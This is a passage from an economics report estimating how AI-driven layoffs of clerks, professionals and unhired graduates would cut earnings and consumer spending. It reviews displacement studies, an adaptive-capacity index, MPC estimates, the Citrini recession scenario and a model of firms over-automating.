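| Men aged 31–40 | 1.2 | 8% |
| Men aged 41–50 | 1.8 | 16% |
| Men aged 51–60 | 1.8 | 24% |

The loss totals cover twenty years, except for men in their forties (fifteen years) and fifties (ten years). Men in their twenties lost a lot relative to their pay at the time, but that pay was low and would have risen steeply, so they lost a modest share of their future earnings. Men in their fifties lost almost a quarter of what they would have earned in their last ten working years. Younger men's losses also depended most on the state of the economy. They lost 1.7 years of pay in expansions and 4.0 in recessions, compared with 1.7 and 2.1 for men in their fifties. Men with six or more years at the firm lost 2.0 years of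 pay on average, somewhat more than the average for the whole group.

Office workers are scarce in these studies, but the Pennsylvania records include a few. People who had worked in finance, insurance and real estate were only 3.5 percent behind after five years, compared with 40 percent for workers from steel and other primary metals. Jacobson and colleagues suggest that financial skills may transfer easily between employers, or that displaced workers found similar jobs because the industry was growing quickly. The second explanation would be bad news for workers who lose jobs to AI, since a claims clerk will not find other insurers hiring if the whole industry is automating claims. The sample was small, at 183 people.

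### When the occupation itself shrinks or changes

Researchers disagree about why the losses last. According to a 2021 brief from the research organization Equitable Growth, most of the long-term decline comes from breaking up good matches between workers and employers, and much less from lost seniority or skills. If so, a laid-off bookkeeper would lose pay even if bookkeeping were thriving. The Pennsylvania results partly fit this explanation, since manufacturing workers who found jobs in exactly the same industry were still 17 percent behind after five years. But those who had to leave manufacturing were 38 percent behind, so it also matters whether jobs remain in a person's old line of work.

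*Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss* (Braxton and Taska, 2023) attributes 45 percent of the fall in earnings after job loss to technology. Braxton and Taska used online job advertisements to measure how much employers raised their computer and software requirements in each occupation between 2007 and 2017, then combined these measures with a national survey of displaced workers. Workers from the occupations that changed fastest lost the most earnings. They argue that employers still create jobs in the old occupation but want skills the displaced workers lack, so these workers move to lower-paying occupations that use their existing skills. An occupation can therefore keep growing without rehiring the people it displaced. Firms that adopted GitHub Copilot continued to hire experienced engineers but became choosier about them, which suggests that something similar could happen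 to programmers.

Sarah Bana compared people displaced from different occupations in the same state and year, and found that those from shrinking occupations were out of work for significantly longer and earned less once they found a job. The average earnings loss is smaller across everyone in a declining occupation, including those who never lost a job. The Swedish study *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* found that workers facing decline lost 2 to 5 percent of their total earnings between 1986 and 2013, and that the lowest earners in each occupation lost considerably more.

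The automation of American telephone exchanges offers the clearest comparison between people already in a job and those who come after them. Around 1920, connecting calls by hand as an operator was one of the most common jobs for young women. Over the next twenty years AT&T, the dominant telephone company, replaced most local operators with mechanical switching, one city at a time. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, compared cities that had switched with cities that had not. Once a city switched, the number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators fell by 50 to 80 percent. These jobs were about 2 percent of employment in that age group. But because turnover was high, automation may have closed off a first job for 10 to 15 percent of the largest cohorts.

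Feigenbaum and Gross linked census records through a genealogy website so they could follow individual telephone operators who married and changed their names. Ten years later, operators in cities that had automated were less likely to be working than similar operators elsewhere, and those who worked were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations. Older operators were especially likely to leave the workforce. Young women who reached working age after the change fared much better, and were as likely to have jobs as young women before them. Many became typists and secretaries at similar pay, while others took lower-paid work such as food service. Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign that local wages had fallen much. Their best explanation is that employers in other industries found new uses for young women who would once have become operators. That happened less in manufacturing cities and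 during the Great Depression.

The young women who did not become operators could become secretaries because office work was expanding. Office work is now highly exposed to AI. Generative AI also affects many related occupations at once, whereas automatic telephone switching eliminated only one. A similar recovery would require growing demand for work that AI does badly. That could happen, since employment of young home health aides has grown, but those jobs pay much less than the professional work graduates expected.

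Among workers exposed to Chinese imports, high earners recovered much better than low earners. David Autor, David Dorn, Gordon Hanson and Jae Song used Social Security records to follow American manufacturing workers from 1991 to 2007. Those in industries where Chinese imports grew fastest earned less over the period and were more likely to go on disability benefits. Low earners tended to move to other manufacturers, where they again faced competition from imports. High earners lost little when they changed employers and more often left manufacturing. If AI job loss followed the same pattern, a laid-off payroll clerk might move to a medical office and lose that job to the same software a few years later.

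### The adaptive capacity index

Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, tried to estimate in advance who would cope. Their index gives each of 356 occupations, covering 95.9 percent of American workers, a score built from four measures:

- *Liquid wealth*: the occupation's median savings, leaving out homes, vehicles and businesses and subtracting unsecured debt.
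- *Transferable skills*: how closely the occupation's skills resemble those of all other occupations, counting large and growing occupations more heavily.
- *Density*: how many jobs of any kind there are per square mile in the metropolitan areas where people in the occupation work.
- *Age*: the share of workers aged 55 or older, which lowers the score.

Each occupation's score is the percentile rank of its average on four measures, which are put on a common scale by counting standard deviations from the mean. General office clerks score 22 out of 100, so 22 percent of American workers are in occupations with a lower score. Secretaries outside legal, medical and executive offices score 14 and receptionists 30. Financial analysts score 99, and marketing managers and web designers 100.

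Workers exposed to AI have more capacity to adapt to losing a job than other workers on average, largely because they have more savings. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter of the workforce, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-median capacity to adapt. Another 6.1 million, or 4.2 percent of the workforce, are in exposed occupations in the bottom quarter for that capacity. Most of these 6.1 million do clerical and administrative work, and about 86 percent are women, according to Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*.

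The office clerks in invented case A are the largest occupation in the vulnerable group, while the software developers and lawyers in invented case B are among the exposed workers with high capacity.

The count of vulnerable workers is uncertain. In a version Manning and Aguirre published as a book chapter, the index covers 300 occupations, and only 3.3 million workers are both highly exposed and low in capacity to adjust. The share of exposed workers with above-median capacity is nearly the same, at 69 percent compared with 71 percent. The finding that most exposed workers have some means to adjust therefore looks more reliable than the count of those who do not.

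Each of the four measures counts equally in the index, regardless of how much it matters for recovery. Savings probably help people through unemployment more than they help them find a good job. Manning and Aguirre cite Austrian evidence that severance worth two months' pay lengthened job searches without raising later wages. The age measure counts only older workers as disadvantaged, although recent research they cite finds that displacement costs are highest among the youngest and oldest workers. An occupation's score also hides large differences among its workers. A 30-year-old network architect in San Francisco with varied experience gets the same score as a 56-year-old network architect who has spent an entire career at one small firm in a smaller city.

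### Objections to the index

In *Discussion of "AI Exposure and the Adaptive Capacity of Workers"* (2025), the economist Dimitris Papanikolaou's main criticism of an earlier draft was that workers exposed to AI are not necessarily displaced, since automating a few tasks can raise demand for the people who do the rest. Manning and Aguirre agree, and present the index only as a guide to who would struggle if they were displaced.

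His second point is a stronger reason to doubt that professionals will cope. Even when technology raises demand for an occupation, the people already in it may lose. Papanikolaou draws on his research with Leonid Kogan and others on American workers between 1980 and 2010. When new technology replaced routine work, earnings fell for workers regardless of age, education or pay. When it made workers more productive, newcomers to the occupation gained, but many existing workers lost, especially older people and those paid more than their colleagues. High pay may reflect knowledge of a particular way of working, which loses value when the work changes.

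Other studies conflict on whether education protects people. Manning and Aguirre cite one in which wages fell 20 percent for displaced workers with bachelor's degrees and 3 percent for high school dropouts, but also Swedish research that found smaller losses among the better educated. The trade evidence supports the Swedish result, since high earners changed jobs with little loss. But those workers could move to industries that imports did not threaten, while a displaced lawyer might find that AI has also reached compliance, consulting and contract work.

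This is also the main weakness of the index. Manning and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence comes mostly from localized layoffs, so the index works best when a worker loses a job and related occupations remain stable. The formula for transferable skills makes the problem concrete:

T_i = Σ_j [E_j × s_ij × (1 + g_j)] ÷ Σ_j [E_j × (1 + g_j)]

T_i is the transferability score of occupation i. For every other occupation j, E is the number of jobs today, s is how similar its skills are to those of occupation i, and g is the growth that the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects from 2024 to 2034. An occupation that the Bureau expects to shrink by 10 percent still counts at nine-tenths of its present size. The formula does not account for how exposed to AI the jobs a worker might move to are. An office clerk therefore gets substantial credit for being able to become a receptionist or a billing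 clerk, although AI could eliminate those jobs at the same time. Giving less weight to exposed occupations would probably lower scores most for office workers with the narrowest skills, but it could lower those of professionals too.

Early evidence suggests that how workers fare after their employer adopts AI depends a lot on whether the employer is growing. *Labor, Despite AI* (Chequer, Herkenhoff and colleagues, 2026) linked Census Bureau surveys of firms to their workers' tax records. At firms that adopted AI in 2021 or 2022, pay grew 2 to 3 percent faster for the most exposed tenth of workers than for their colleagues, and they were no more likely to lose their jobs. But at adopting firms that reduced their workforce, exposed workers did about 6 to 7 percent worse two years after adoption. The pay records end in 2023, so they mostly reflect the effects of AI systems much weaker than today's.

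### People who are never hired

Graduates who can't find a first job have no previous wage, so economists compare people who finished their education in bad years with people who finished in good ones. Philip Oreopoulos, Till von Wachter and Andrew Heisz found that Canadian college graduates started with earnings about 9 percent lower when unemployment at graduation was 5 percentage points higher. The gap halved within five years and closed after about ten. Graduates caught up mainly by moving to better-paying employers, and the least advantaged caught up more slowly or not at all. Lisa Kahn found that among white American men who graduated between 1979 and 1989, those who graduated into a worse economy earned less throughout the period she studied, which was well over a decade.

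Young people who lose a job recover at a similar pace. Manning and Aguirre cite a study in which young displaced men initially earned 18.3 percent less and still earned 9.1 percent less after five years.

The comparison between AI and recessions is weakest on duration, because recessions end. *Understanding the Scarring Effect of Recessions* presents a theory in which employers in skilled occupations raise their hiring standards during a downturn, shutting out both newcomers and people who have lost their jobs. When standards fall again, a graduate who spent two years working in a coffee shop has a chance to move into skilled work. If AI permanently does the work that junior analysts used to do, that chance may never come. The payroll evidence also suggests that AI replaces textbook knowledge but leaves experience valuable. If so, the first job matters more, because people who are never hired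 do not gain that experience.

The effects may be milder than those of a recession, which reduces hiring almost everywhere. The gap in young people's employment has so far opened mainly in occupations exposed to AI, while overall unemployment is low. Graduates can still look for work elsewhere, and students who have not yet chosen a field can avoid those where few employers are hiring. The young women who would have become telephone operators adjusted in this way. Recent graduates have less room to adjust because they have already paid for a degree in accounting or computer science.

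### How long losses might last in cases A, B and C

A rough estimate for each case can replace L × D in the formula. The figures below are guesses based on this evidence. They are totals of the pay lost per person over the following twenty years, before taxes and benefits, with future losses discounted at 5 percent a year.

For case A, the 100,000 clerical and customer-service workers, a loss of one to two years of pay per worker seems a reasonable estimate. Long-tenured men lost one year of pay when unemployment was below 5 percent, and a permanent 15 percent loss would add up to two years. The short tenure of many customer service representatives should lower the figure, while the low savings and narrow skills of many clerks raise it. If the layoffs came during a deep recession, the loss could exceed three years of pay, as it did for women displaced in past recessions. Some of these workers,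 particularly those over 55, would probably never work again.

The range for professionals in case B is wider, from half a year to two and a half years of lost pay. They would lose about half a year's pay if they fared like the Pennsylvania finance workers, whose losses nearly vanished within five years. A permanent 20 percent pay cut, the size one study found for displaced graduates, would cost them about two and a half years' pay. Most would probably find work within a year, but senior people whose pay depended on expertise that AI now supplies could lose far more than the average.

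The graduates in case C, who are never hired, could plausibly lose between half a year and two years of pay each. The Canadian graduates' losses, which started at 9 percent and faded over ten years, add up to a little under half a year of pay. If all 100,000 graduates in case C started as receptionists, earning 37 percent less than they expected, and caught up over ten years, they would each lose about one and three-quarter years of pay. Both calculations assume that entry-level work returns. If it doesn't, the losses could last well into the graduates' thirties and forties.

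| Invented case | Pay lost per person, in years of the original pay | Total for 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| A: clerical workers | 1 to 2 | $4.5 billion to $9 billion |
| B: professionals | 0.5 to 2.5 | $7.5 billion to $37.5 billion |
| C: graduates never hired | 0.5 to 2 | $3 billion to $12 billion |

Case B probably causes the largest loss in total pay, but this is less certain than the difference in salaries suggests. If professionals recovered as quickly as the finance workers did, and clerks as slowly as in the upper guess, the loss would be slightly larger in case A, even though its jobs pay less than a third as much.

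## How much spending falls when different households lose pay

The totals for cases A, B and C count lost pay, but shops and landlords lose only the part of that pay that people would have spent. How large that part is depends on each household's marginal propensity to consume (MPC). For a wave of job loss, the first-round fall in spending, before businesses that lose customers cut staff of their own, is:

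ΔC = Σ N_g × L_g × (1 − r_g) × MPC_g, summed over all groups g

N is again the number of people and L the pay each loses. The replacement rate, r, is the share of lost pay that unemployment insurance makes up. The last two terms together are the response R in the general formula. An office clerk who loses $3,750 a month and gets 45 percent of it back in benefits is about $2,060 a month short. With an MPC of 0.8, the clerk's household cuts its spending by about $1,650 a month.

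### What unemployment benefits replace

Unemployment insurance in the United States typically replaces around 45 percent of pre-tax pay, according to *Consumer Spending During Unemployment* (Ganong and Noel 2019). Benefits lasted six months in 17 of the 20 states studied. States also cap the weekly payment, so the share of pay replaced falls as pay rises above the level where the cap applies.

Suppose a state pays unemployment benefits equal to half of a worker's previous wage, up to $600 a week, for 26 weeks. A clerk who earned $45,000 a year would get $433 a week. A lawyer who earned $150,000 would get the $600 maximum, which is 21 percent of the previous wage. If both stayed out of work for a year, benefits would replace 25 percent of the clerk's lost pay and 10 percent of the lawyer's.

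Graduates who can't find work usually get no unemployment benefits, because the rules require a substantial record of recent work. Many people who have such a record don't get benefits either. In 2015, only 27 percent of unemployed households received them, and only 11 percent did in Florida, which has strict rules.

Ganong and Noel followed 182,000 households that had accounts at Chase, a large American bank, and received unemployment benefits between 2014 and 2016. Their monthly spending on nondurables, such as groceries, fuel, clothing and utilities, fell 6 percent when unemployment began, then by less than 1 percent a month while benefits continued. When benefits ran out, people who were still unemployed cut their spending by another 12 percent. They had known the end date for months, but few had saved enough to soften the drop. They spent 16 percent less on groceries and 15 percent less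 at drugstores, while their payments on utilities, insurance and debts fell much less. In Florida, the second drop came after four months, when benefits there ended.

Ganong and Noel estimated an MPC by comparing states with generous and meager benefits. Each extra dollar of benefits raised spending on nondurables by 27 cents within about a month. This figure excludes cars, furniture, most rent and later purchases. Their rough estimate for all spending, scaled up from food purchases, is 77 cents, with an upper limit of 83 cents. The households they studied had a median of $1,250 in their checking accounts, so their behavior is a better guide to the clerical workers in case A than to the professionals in case B.

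### Why some households cut back more than others

Liquid wealth, meaning savings a household can spend at once, is the best-documented reason some households cut spending more than others when they lose pay. Ganong and Noel found that households with few liquid assets made larger cuts, both when unemployment began and when benefits ended. Credit did little to help, since balances on Chase credit cards rose by only about $20 a month. *Wealth, Race, and Consumption Smoothing of Typical Income Shocks* (Ganong, Jones and colleagues, 2020) used firm-wide changes in pay to study ordinary ups and downs in income. It found that a 10 percent change in income changed spending by about 2 percent on average. Spending by Black and Hispanic households was twice as sensitive as spending by white households, and differences in wealth accounted for nearly all of the gap.

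Well-paid people can have little money they can spend quickly. Economists call people "wealthy hand-to-mouth" if they own a lot but can't easily spend it, usually because it is in a house or a retirement account. A software developer with $400,000 of home equity and $5,000 in the bank may have to cut back almost as quickly as a clerk. Large fixed payments make this worse, because households try to keep paying their mortgages, loans and insurance and have to cut other spending more.

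A second earner helps mostly by already having a job. In Ganong and Noel's sample, the person who lost work had earned 64 percent of the household's pay, so more than a third of it continued. Patterson cites research that found spouses barely increase their own earnings when the head of the family loses a job, and she notes that married workers have lower MPCs. Couples lose this protection if both partners lose work, which is more likely when AI affects many office occupations at once. A claims clerk married to an electrician is therefore better protected than one married to a bookkeeper, while a clerk who lives alone has only savings and benefits.

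Age matters partly because young workers have had less time to save. But they may have parents who can help, which would shift part of the loss to the parents' savings and reduce the immediate fall in spending.

How much households with savings cut their spending depends mostly on whether the loss of pay is temporary or lasting. A 45-year-old lawyer might expect to work for 20 more years and live for 40, and want to keep spending steady. Ignoring interest and taxes, a one-time loss of $150,000 would reduce the lawyer's spending by $3,750 a year, or 2.5 cents for each dollar lost. If the lawyer instead earned $30,000 less every year until retirement, the total loss would be $600,000, and spending would fall by $15,000 a year, or 50 cents for each dollar of annual pay lost. A household with no savings would cut its spending by most of the loss in either case.

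The evidence is consistent with this. Patterson compared spending on nondurables after the one-off tax rebates of 2001 and 2008 with spending after people became unemployed, which usually lowers pay for years. The average MPC was 0.25 for the rebates and 0.41 for unemployment. But the comparison doesn't isolate duration, because rebates are also smaller than the pay lost to unemployment, and they are gains instead of losses.

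For the households Ganong and Noel studied, the immediate shortage of cash explained most of the first cut in spending. At the start of unemployment, household income fell by $470 and nondurable spending fell by $158. The MPC of 27 cents per dollar accounts for $127 of that cut, so the prospect of lower pay in later years could explain little of it. Professionals with savings would probably respond more to their expected future pay. A programmer who expects to find a similar job by spring has little reason to cancel a vacation, but has good reason to move to a cheaper apartment after concluding that the old salary won't return.

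### Who loses pay in a recession

Patterson's study is the main source of MPCs by type of worker, and how far they apply to AI job loss depends on her method. She used a household survey, the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, which recorded only food spending for most of its history. To estimate total spending from each family's food bill and characteristics, she used the Consumer Expenditure Survey, a government survey of household purchases. She then took people who had a job in one round of the Panel Study and compared those who were unemployed two years later with those who weren't. If earnings fell by $30,000 more for the unemployed group and household spending fell by $15,000 more, the MPC is 0.5.

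She needed unemployment to identify the effect because simply comparing changes in pay with changes in spending gave an MPC close to zero, which she attributes to bias.

The results differ sharply by past pay. The pay bands are in 2010 dollars, and the second column raises them by 50 percent to roughly adjust for inflation.

| Past yearly pay, 2010 dollars | Roughly, in 2026 dollars | Spending cut per dollar of pay lost |
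|---|---|---|
| Under $22,000 | Under $33,000 | 92 cents |
| $22,000–35,000 | $33,000–53,000 | 68 cents |
| $35,000–48,000 | $53,000–72,000 | 56 cents |
| $48,000–65,000 | $72,000–98,000 | 35 cents |
| Over $65,000 | Over $98,000 | 19 cents |

The figures are for men who are not Black, before a small adjustment for age. Patterson's estimates are about 14 cents lower for women with the same pay and higher for Black workers, especially young ones. Each figure is imprecise, with a standard error of about 70 cents. The ranking is more credible than the levels, because she also found higher MPCs among low earners when she used tax rebates and when she used Italian data.

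Patterson divides the fall in spending by lost pay before taxes and benefits, so her figures already account for unemployment insurance and replace (1 − r) × MPC in the formula. Multiplying them by (1 − r) would count the benefits twice. The figure for high earners is low partly because taxes would have taken a good share of the pay they lost.

Workers with high marginal propensities to consume (MPCs) tend to lose more pay in recessions, and this pattern is clearest at the extremes. Among Black men aged 25 to 35 who had earned less than $22,000, earnings fell by about 2 percent for each 1 percent fall in national output, and their MPC was above 1. The earnings of non-Black women over 55 who had earned $48,000 to $65,000 hardly changed. Most of this pattern arises within firms. Patterson (2020) explains in *The most exposed workers in the coronavirus recession are also key consumers* that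 in a downturn an employer tends to lay off the receptionist before the scientist.

Her estimate of how much this overlap matters changed between versions. The 2020 draft put the economy-wide MPC at 0.29, which is 28 percent higher than the 0.23 expected if a recession changed everyone's earnings in the same proportion. The published paper revises that 28 percent to 20 percent. The draft also used the standard multiplier, 1 ÷ (1 − MPC), which adds up the later rounds in which one person's lost spending becomes another's lost income. The higher MPC raised the multiplier from 1.30 to 1.42. The part above 1 is the amplification of the original shock, and it grew from 0.30 to 0.42, or by about 40 percent. That 40 percent is not comparable with the 28 or 20 percent, which measure the increase in the MPC.

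Bilbiie, Galaasen and colleagues (2025), in *HANKSSON*, dispute whether this overlap makes recessions worse at all. They used records of actual spending, income and wealth for the population of Norway. With earnings from work alone, they found the same pattern as Patterson, though weaker. The pattern disappeared when they used disposable income, which includes capital income, taxes and transfers. Transfers protect people with high MPCs, while capital income goes mostly to people with low MPCs and falls sharply in recessions. The result barely changed when they applied the less progressive American tax and transfer system to the Norwegian data. Patterson, however, still found a large overlap when she used total household income in the American survey. The two studies reach different conclusions about the United States, and only the Norwegian one uses direct records of spending.

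Layoffs of well-paid professionals could reverse the overlap. If cases A and B happened together, Patterson's figures imply that spending would fall by about 30 cents per dollar of lost pay. A simple average of the two groups' figures, 68 and 19 cents, is 44 cents, but the professionals have the lower figure and lose more than three-quarters of the pay. The covariance between MPC and lost pay would then be −0.13, whereas it was positive in the recessions Patterson studied.

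So far the job losses have fallen mainly on young people, who tend to have low pay and little saved. The covariance between the pay households lose and how much they cut spending per dollar lost would turn negative only if experienced, well-paid workers began to lose their jobs in large numbers. Layoffs confined to clerks would leave it positive.

### What the top earners' share of spending means

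Others argue the opposite, that layoffs of professionals would hurt spending unusually badly because high earners do most of it. Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, estimates that the top fifth of American earners account for 47 to 65 percent of consumer spending (central estimate 59 percent). Chen concludes that a technology that cuts white-collar pay or jobs would reduce consumption by far more than its direct effect on labor's share of income. Chen presents the paper as a stress test of what would happen if AI spread very fast, not as a forecast.

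In the best-known estimate, Mark Zandi of the economic research firm Moody's Analytics calculated in 2025 that the top tenth of earners made 49.2 percent of all consumer spending (Bloomberg, *Top 10% of Earners Drive a Growing Share of US Consumer Spending*, 2025). Moody's later changed its method to account for taxes, which cut the estimate to 45.8 percent, according to a Bloomberg column republished by Advisor Perspectives (2026).

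Government estimates are about half that. *Have U.S. consumers gone “K-shaped”?* (Horwich, 2026) reports that the top tenth's share of spending was 23 percent in the 2024 Consumer Expenditure Survey and 25.7 percent in 2023 in an experimental official series that adjusts the survey to match national accounts. The survey puts the top fifth's share at 38 percent, which is outside Chen's range.

The estimates differ mainly because Moody's infers spending from income and saving instead of measuring purchases. It uses Federal Reserve data on wealth and financial flows to estimate how much each income group saves, and counts the rest of the group's disposable income as spending. Any error in the income or saving figures becomes an error in spending. Antoine Levy, an economist at Berkeley, objects that the top tenth receive only 30 to 37 percent of income after taxes and transfers. Since they also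 save a larger share of their income than others do, their share of spending should be lower still.

The survey has the reverse problem. It captures less than 60 percent of the consumer spending in the national accounts, Horwich reports, and the highest earners are the most reluctant to answer. Hoham and Yang, in *Consumption concentration may be up, adding slightly to economic fragility*, note that the top fifth have 47 percent of income in this survey but 60 percent in the Federal Reserve's, which covers rich households better. Using Moody's method with an adjustment for taxes, they estimate that the top fifth accounted for an average of 57 percent of spending from 2020 to mid-2025. The true share probably lies between the survey's figure and theirs. Zandi told Bloomberg that he was more confident of the rise over recent decades than of the level.

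Even if the top fifth account for 57 percent of spending, that doesn't show how much a laid-off professional would cut. Hoham and Yang also estimate that the group receives 60 percent of earnings. For each percentage point of the nation's earnings, the top fifth therefore account for 0.95 points of its spending, compared with 1.08 points for everyone else. Even if every household cut spending in proportion to its lost pay, a dollar lost by the top fifth would reduce spending by less than a dollar lost by other households. Patterson's figures suggest that high earners cut back less than proportionally.

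The share also includes people whom a layoff can't directly affect, such as retirees and business owners who live on investments. Their spending depends more on asset prices than on jobs. In Hoham and Yang's model of the American economy, raising unemployment from 4 to 6 percent for a year had a small effect on total consumption, while cutting the return on assets from 4 percent to zero had a large one. Shocks to jobs and pay also did less damage in the model of today's economy than in a version based on 1998 data, in which spending was less concentrated. The model describes an ordinary, temporary rise in unemployment, so it doesn't show what lasting job losses among professionals would do. But it contradicts the idea that concentrated spending by itself makes job loss more harmful.

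### Spending in cases A, B and C

Patterson's figures give a first estimate for each case. At 2010 prices, the $45,000 jobs in case A are in her second-lowest pay band and the $150,000 jobs in case B are in the highest. The table assumes a full year of lost pay.

| Invented case | Pay lost | Spending cut per dollar of pay lost | Fall in spending | Fall per job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: clerical workers | $4.5 billion | 68 cents | $3.1 billion | $31,000 |
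| B: professionals | $15 billion | 19 cents | $2.8 billion | $28,000 |
| C: graduates never hired | $6 billion | 25 to 56 cents | $1.5 to $3.3 billion | $15,000 to $33,000 |

Case B takes more than three times as much pay out of the economy as case A but reduces spending by about the same amount. The clerical layoffs in case A therefore reduce spending much more per dollar of lost pay. The difference in total spending is far smaller than the uncertainty in Patterson's estimates, so either case could reduce spending more per job lost.

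The full formula gives a similar answer for the clerks. Under the invented benefit schedule, a clerk would receive about $11,000 over the year and be $34,000 short. Ganong and Noel's rough totals imply that households cut spending by 80 cents for each dollar they are short, so the clerk's household would spend $27,000 less. The professional would be $134,000 short after benefits, so a professional layoff would remove more spending than a clerk's if the household cut back by more than 20 cents per dollar. Patterson's figure for high earners, converted to the same basis, is 21 cents.

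If the losses last, the professional's layoff would probably reduce spending more than the clerk's. Suppose both are out of work for a year and then take permanently lower pay, 20 percent less for the professional and 15 percent less for the clerk. The professional, the 45-year-old lawyer who spreads losses over 40 years, loses $720,000 over a lifetime before tax and benefits, and so spends $18,000 less every year. The clerk, who has no savings, spends $27,000 less in the first year. In each later year the clerk spends $5,400 less, which is 80 percent of the lost pay.

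| Over five years | Clerk | Lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| Pay lost | $72,000 | $270,000 |
| Fall in spending | $49,000 | $90,000 |
| Fall per dollar of pay lost | 68 cents | 33 cents |

In this example, shops lose more from the clerk's layoff in the first year but more from the lawyer's over five years. Subtracting income tax would shrink both totals, the lawyer's by more, without changing their order. The lawyer's first-year figure is optimistic because it assumes enough savings to cover nearly a year of living costs. A lawyer whose wealth is all in a house would have to cut spending much more right away.

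The figures for case C are the least certain, because Patterson studied people aged 25 to 62 who already had jobs. The estimate for graduates depends on how much more they would have spent if a firm had hired them. Patterson also estimated MPCs from people moving into work, and the average across all workers was 25 cents. Her estimate from unemployment, for people with similar pay, is 56 cents. If the graduates would all have worked as receptionists but have no job instead, they would lose $2.2 billion in pay, and spending would fall by between $0.5 billion and $1.2 billion. Much of that fall would be spending that never starts, such as rent and furniture for a first apartment.

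## Whether professional layoffs could set off a fall in demand

The spending estimates for cases A and B leave out further layoffs at businesses that lose customers, some of which buy more AI to replace staff. In a widely read scenario from February 2026, layoffs of well-paid office workers start this sequence, which leads to a deep recession.

### The Citrini scenario

The investment research firm Citrini wrote the scenario with Alap Shah as an imaginary memo from June 2028. In CitriniResearch's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), which the firm calls "a scenario, not a prediction", unemployment has reached 10.2 percent and the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38 percent from its October 2026 peak. The chain has five steps:

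1. AI agents learn to do office work. Companies lay off staff, their profits rise, and they spend much of the savings on more AI.
2. Laid-off professionals find only worse-paid work. A product manager who earned $180,000 ends up driving for Uber for $45,000, and newcomers like her push down the pay of people who already do such jobs.
3. Professionals spend less, but only after two or three quarters, because they live on savings at first. Those who still have jobs also save more, in case they are next.
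4. Companies that sell to consumers lose sales and buy more AI to protect their profits.
5. AI improves, and the next round of layoffs begins.

Falling sales normally make companies invest less, but in the scenario they keep buying AI because it lets them cut payroll. A company that used to spend $100 million a year on staff and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million and $20 million, so its AI budget quadruples while its total costs fall by $15 million. Defaults on business loans and falling house prices then deepen the slump. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, can't end it, because lower interest rates don't make human work scarce again.

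The memo may have contributed to a dip in American share prices the week it appeared, according to Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026). Meng and Chen published a model of an AI-driven financial crisis, but in November 2026 they replaced it with their calculation of how much job loss is consistent with the null results.

CitriniResearch estimates that a 2 percent fall in white-collar employment would cut discretionary spending, on things like travel and restaurant meals, by 3 to 4 percent. The memo doesn't show how it reached this figure, but it assumes that white-collar workers make three-quarters of all discretionary purchases. If 2 percent of them stopped making any, the total would fall by 1.5 percent. The rest of the drop would have to come from layoffs among unusually big spenders, or from office workers who kept their jobs but cut back by about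 2 to 3.5 percent. The scenario therefore depends about as much on workers' fear of losing their jobs as on the layoffs themselves.

The feedback loop between layoffs and spending is weaker than the memo suggests. In an ordinary downturn, each round of lost spending is smaller than the one before. Patterson estimates that high earners cut their spending by 19 cents for each dollar of income they lose, so the rounds would grow only if companies cut more than $5 of professional pay for each dollar of lost sales. If frightened colleagues also cut back and doubled the fall in spending, the threshold would still be about $2.60. But layoffs could continue without any loop because AI keeps getting better, and each wave would reduce spending.

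### Replies from investors and economists

Two days after the memo, the trading firm Citadel Securities published a reply by Frank Flight, *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), which disputes how quickly companies will adopt AI. In survey data, the share of Americans who used generative AI at work every day was roughly stable, and job postings for software engineers were 11 percent higher than a year earlier. Flight expects adoption to follow the usual S-shaped curve, slow at first and slow again once the most profitable uses are taken. If companies tried to automate office work very quickly, demand for computing would raise its price until people were cheaper for some tasks.

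The job postings are weaker evidence than they look, because they don't show whether firms are hiring young developers, whose numbers on ADP's payrolls have fallen. The limit on computing power is a better argument against a collapse within two years, but if suppliers keep building data centers, it will only delay layoffs.

Citadel Securities also argues that the scenario is inconsistent with national accounting. Output equals consumption plus investment, government spending and net exports, so if output rises while consumers spend less, another component must rise. That is true, but the scenario is mostly consistent with it. In its early phase, AI investment booms while consumer spending weakens, and by mid-2027 output is shrinking too.

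Flight's more important point is that profits can still support demand. Owners spend less of an extra dollar than workers do, but companies can also invest profits, and governments can tax them. Flight concludes that a lasting fall in demand would take fast adoption, almost complete replacement of labor, no government response, little new investment and unlimited computing power, all at once. But those are conditions for a permanent collapse, and ordinary recessions begin without any of them.

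Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* that the economist Tyler Cowen and the *Financial Times* columnist Robert Armstrong also criticized the memo. Armstrong later featured a historical argument partly in its favor, based on the "Engels' pause" of the late 18th and early 19th centuries, when British output per person grew while wages stagnated. Robert Allen, the economist who named the pause, told Armstrong that Britain and the United States have been in another one since the early 1970s. This supports the memo's claim that workers can miss out on growth for decades, but not the claim that demand then collapses, because output kept growing in both periods.

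Bloch's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Boom* is a companion scenario that begins with the same technology but ends in prosperity. The two scenarios differ in what happens to the money that companies save.

### Why firms might automate more than is good for them

If layoffs cost companies customers, one might expect companies to hold back. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, explain why they might not, even if every one of them could see the damage coming. In their model, N identical firms sell to the same customers, who include the firms' own workers. Replacing a worker with AI saves a firm

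s = w − c

where w is the wage and c is the cost of having AI do the same work. It also removes spending from the market:

ℓ = λ × (1 − η) × w

Here λ is the share of pay that workers spend on the firms' products, and η is the share of lost pay that a displaced worker recovers through a new job or benefits. The firm that automates keeps all of s but loses only ℓ ÷ N in sales, because the firms split the market equally. Its rivals lose the rest.

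Each additional task is harder to automate with AI, and k measures how quickly that difficulty rises. Firms acting separately automate a share of their work equal to (s − ℓ/N) ÷ k. If they acted together to maximize their combined profits, they would automate only (s − ℓ) ÷ k. The difference is ℓ × (1 − 1/N) ÷ k, which grows with the number of competitors.

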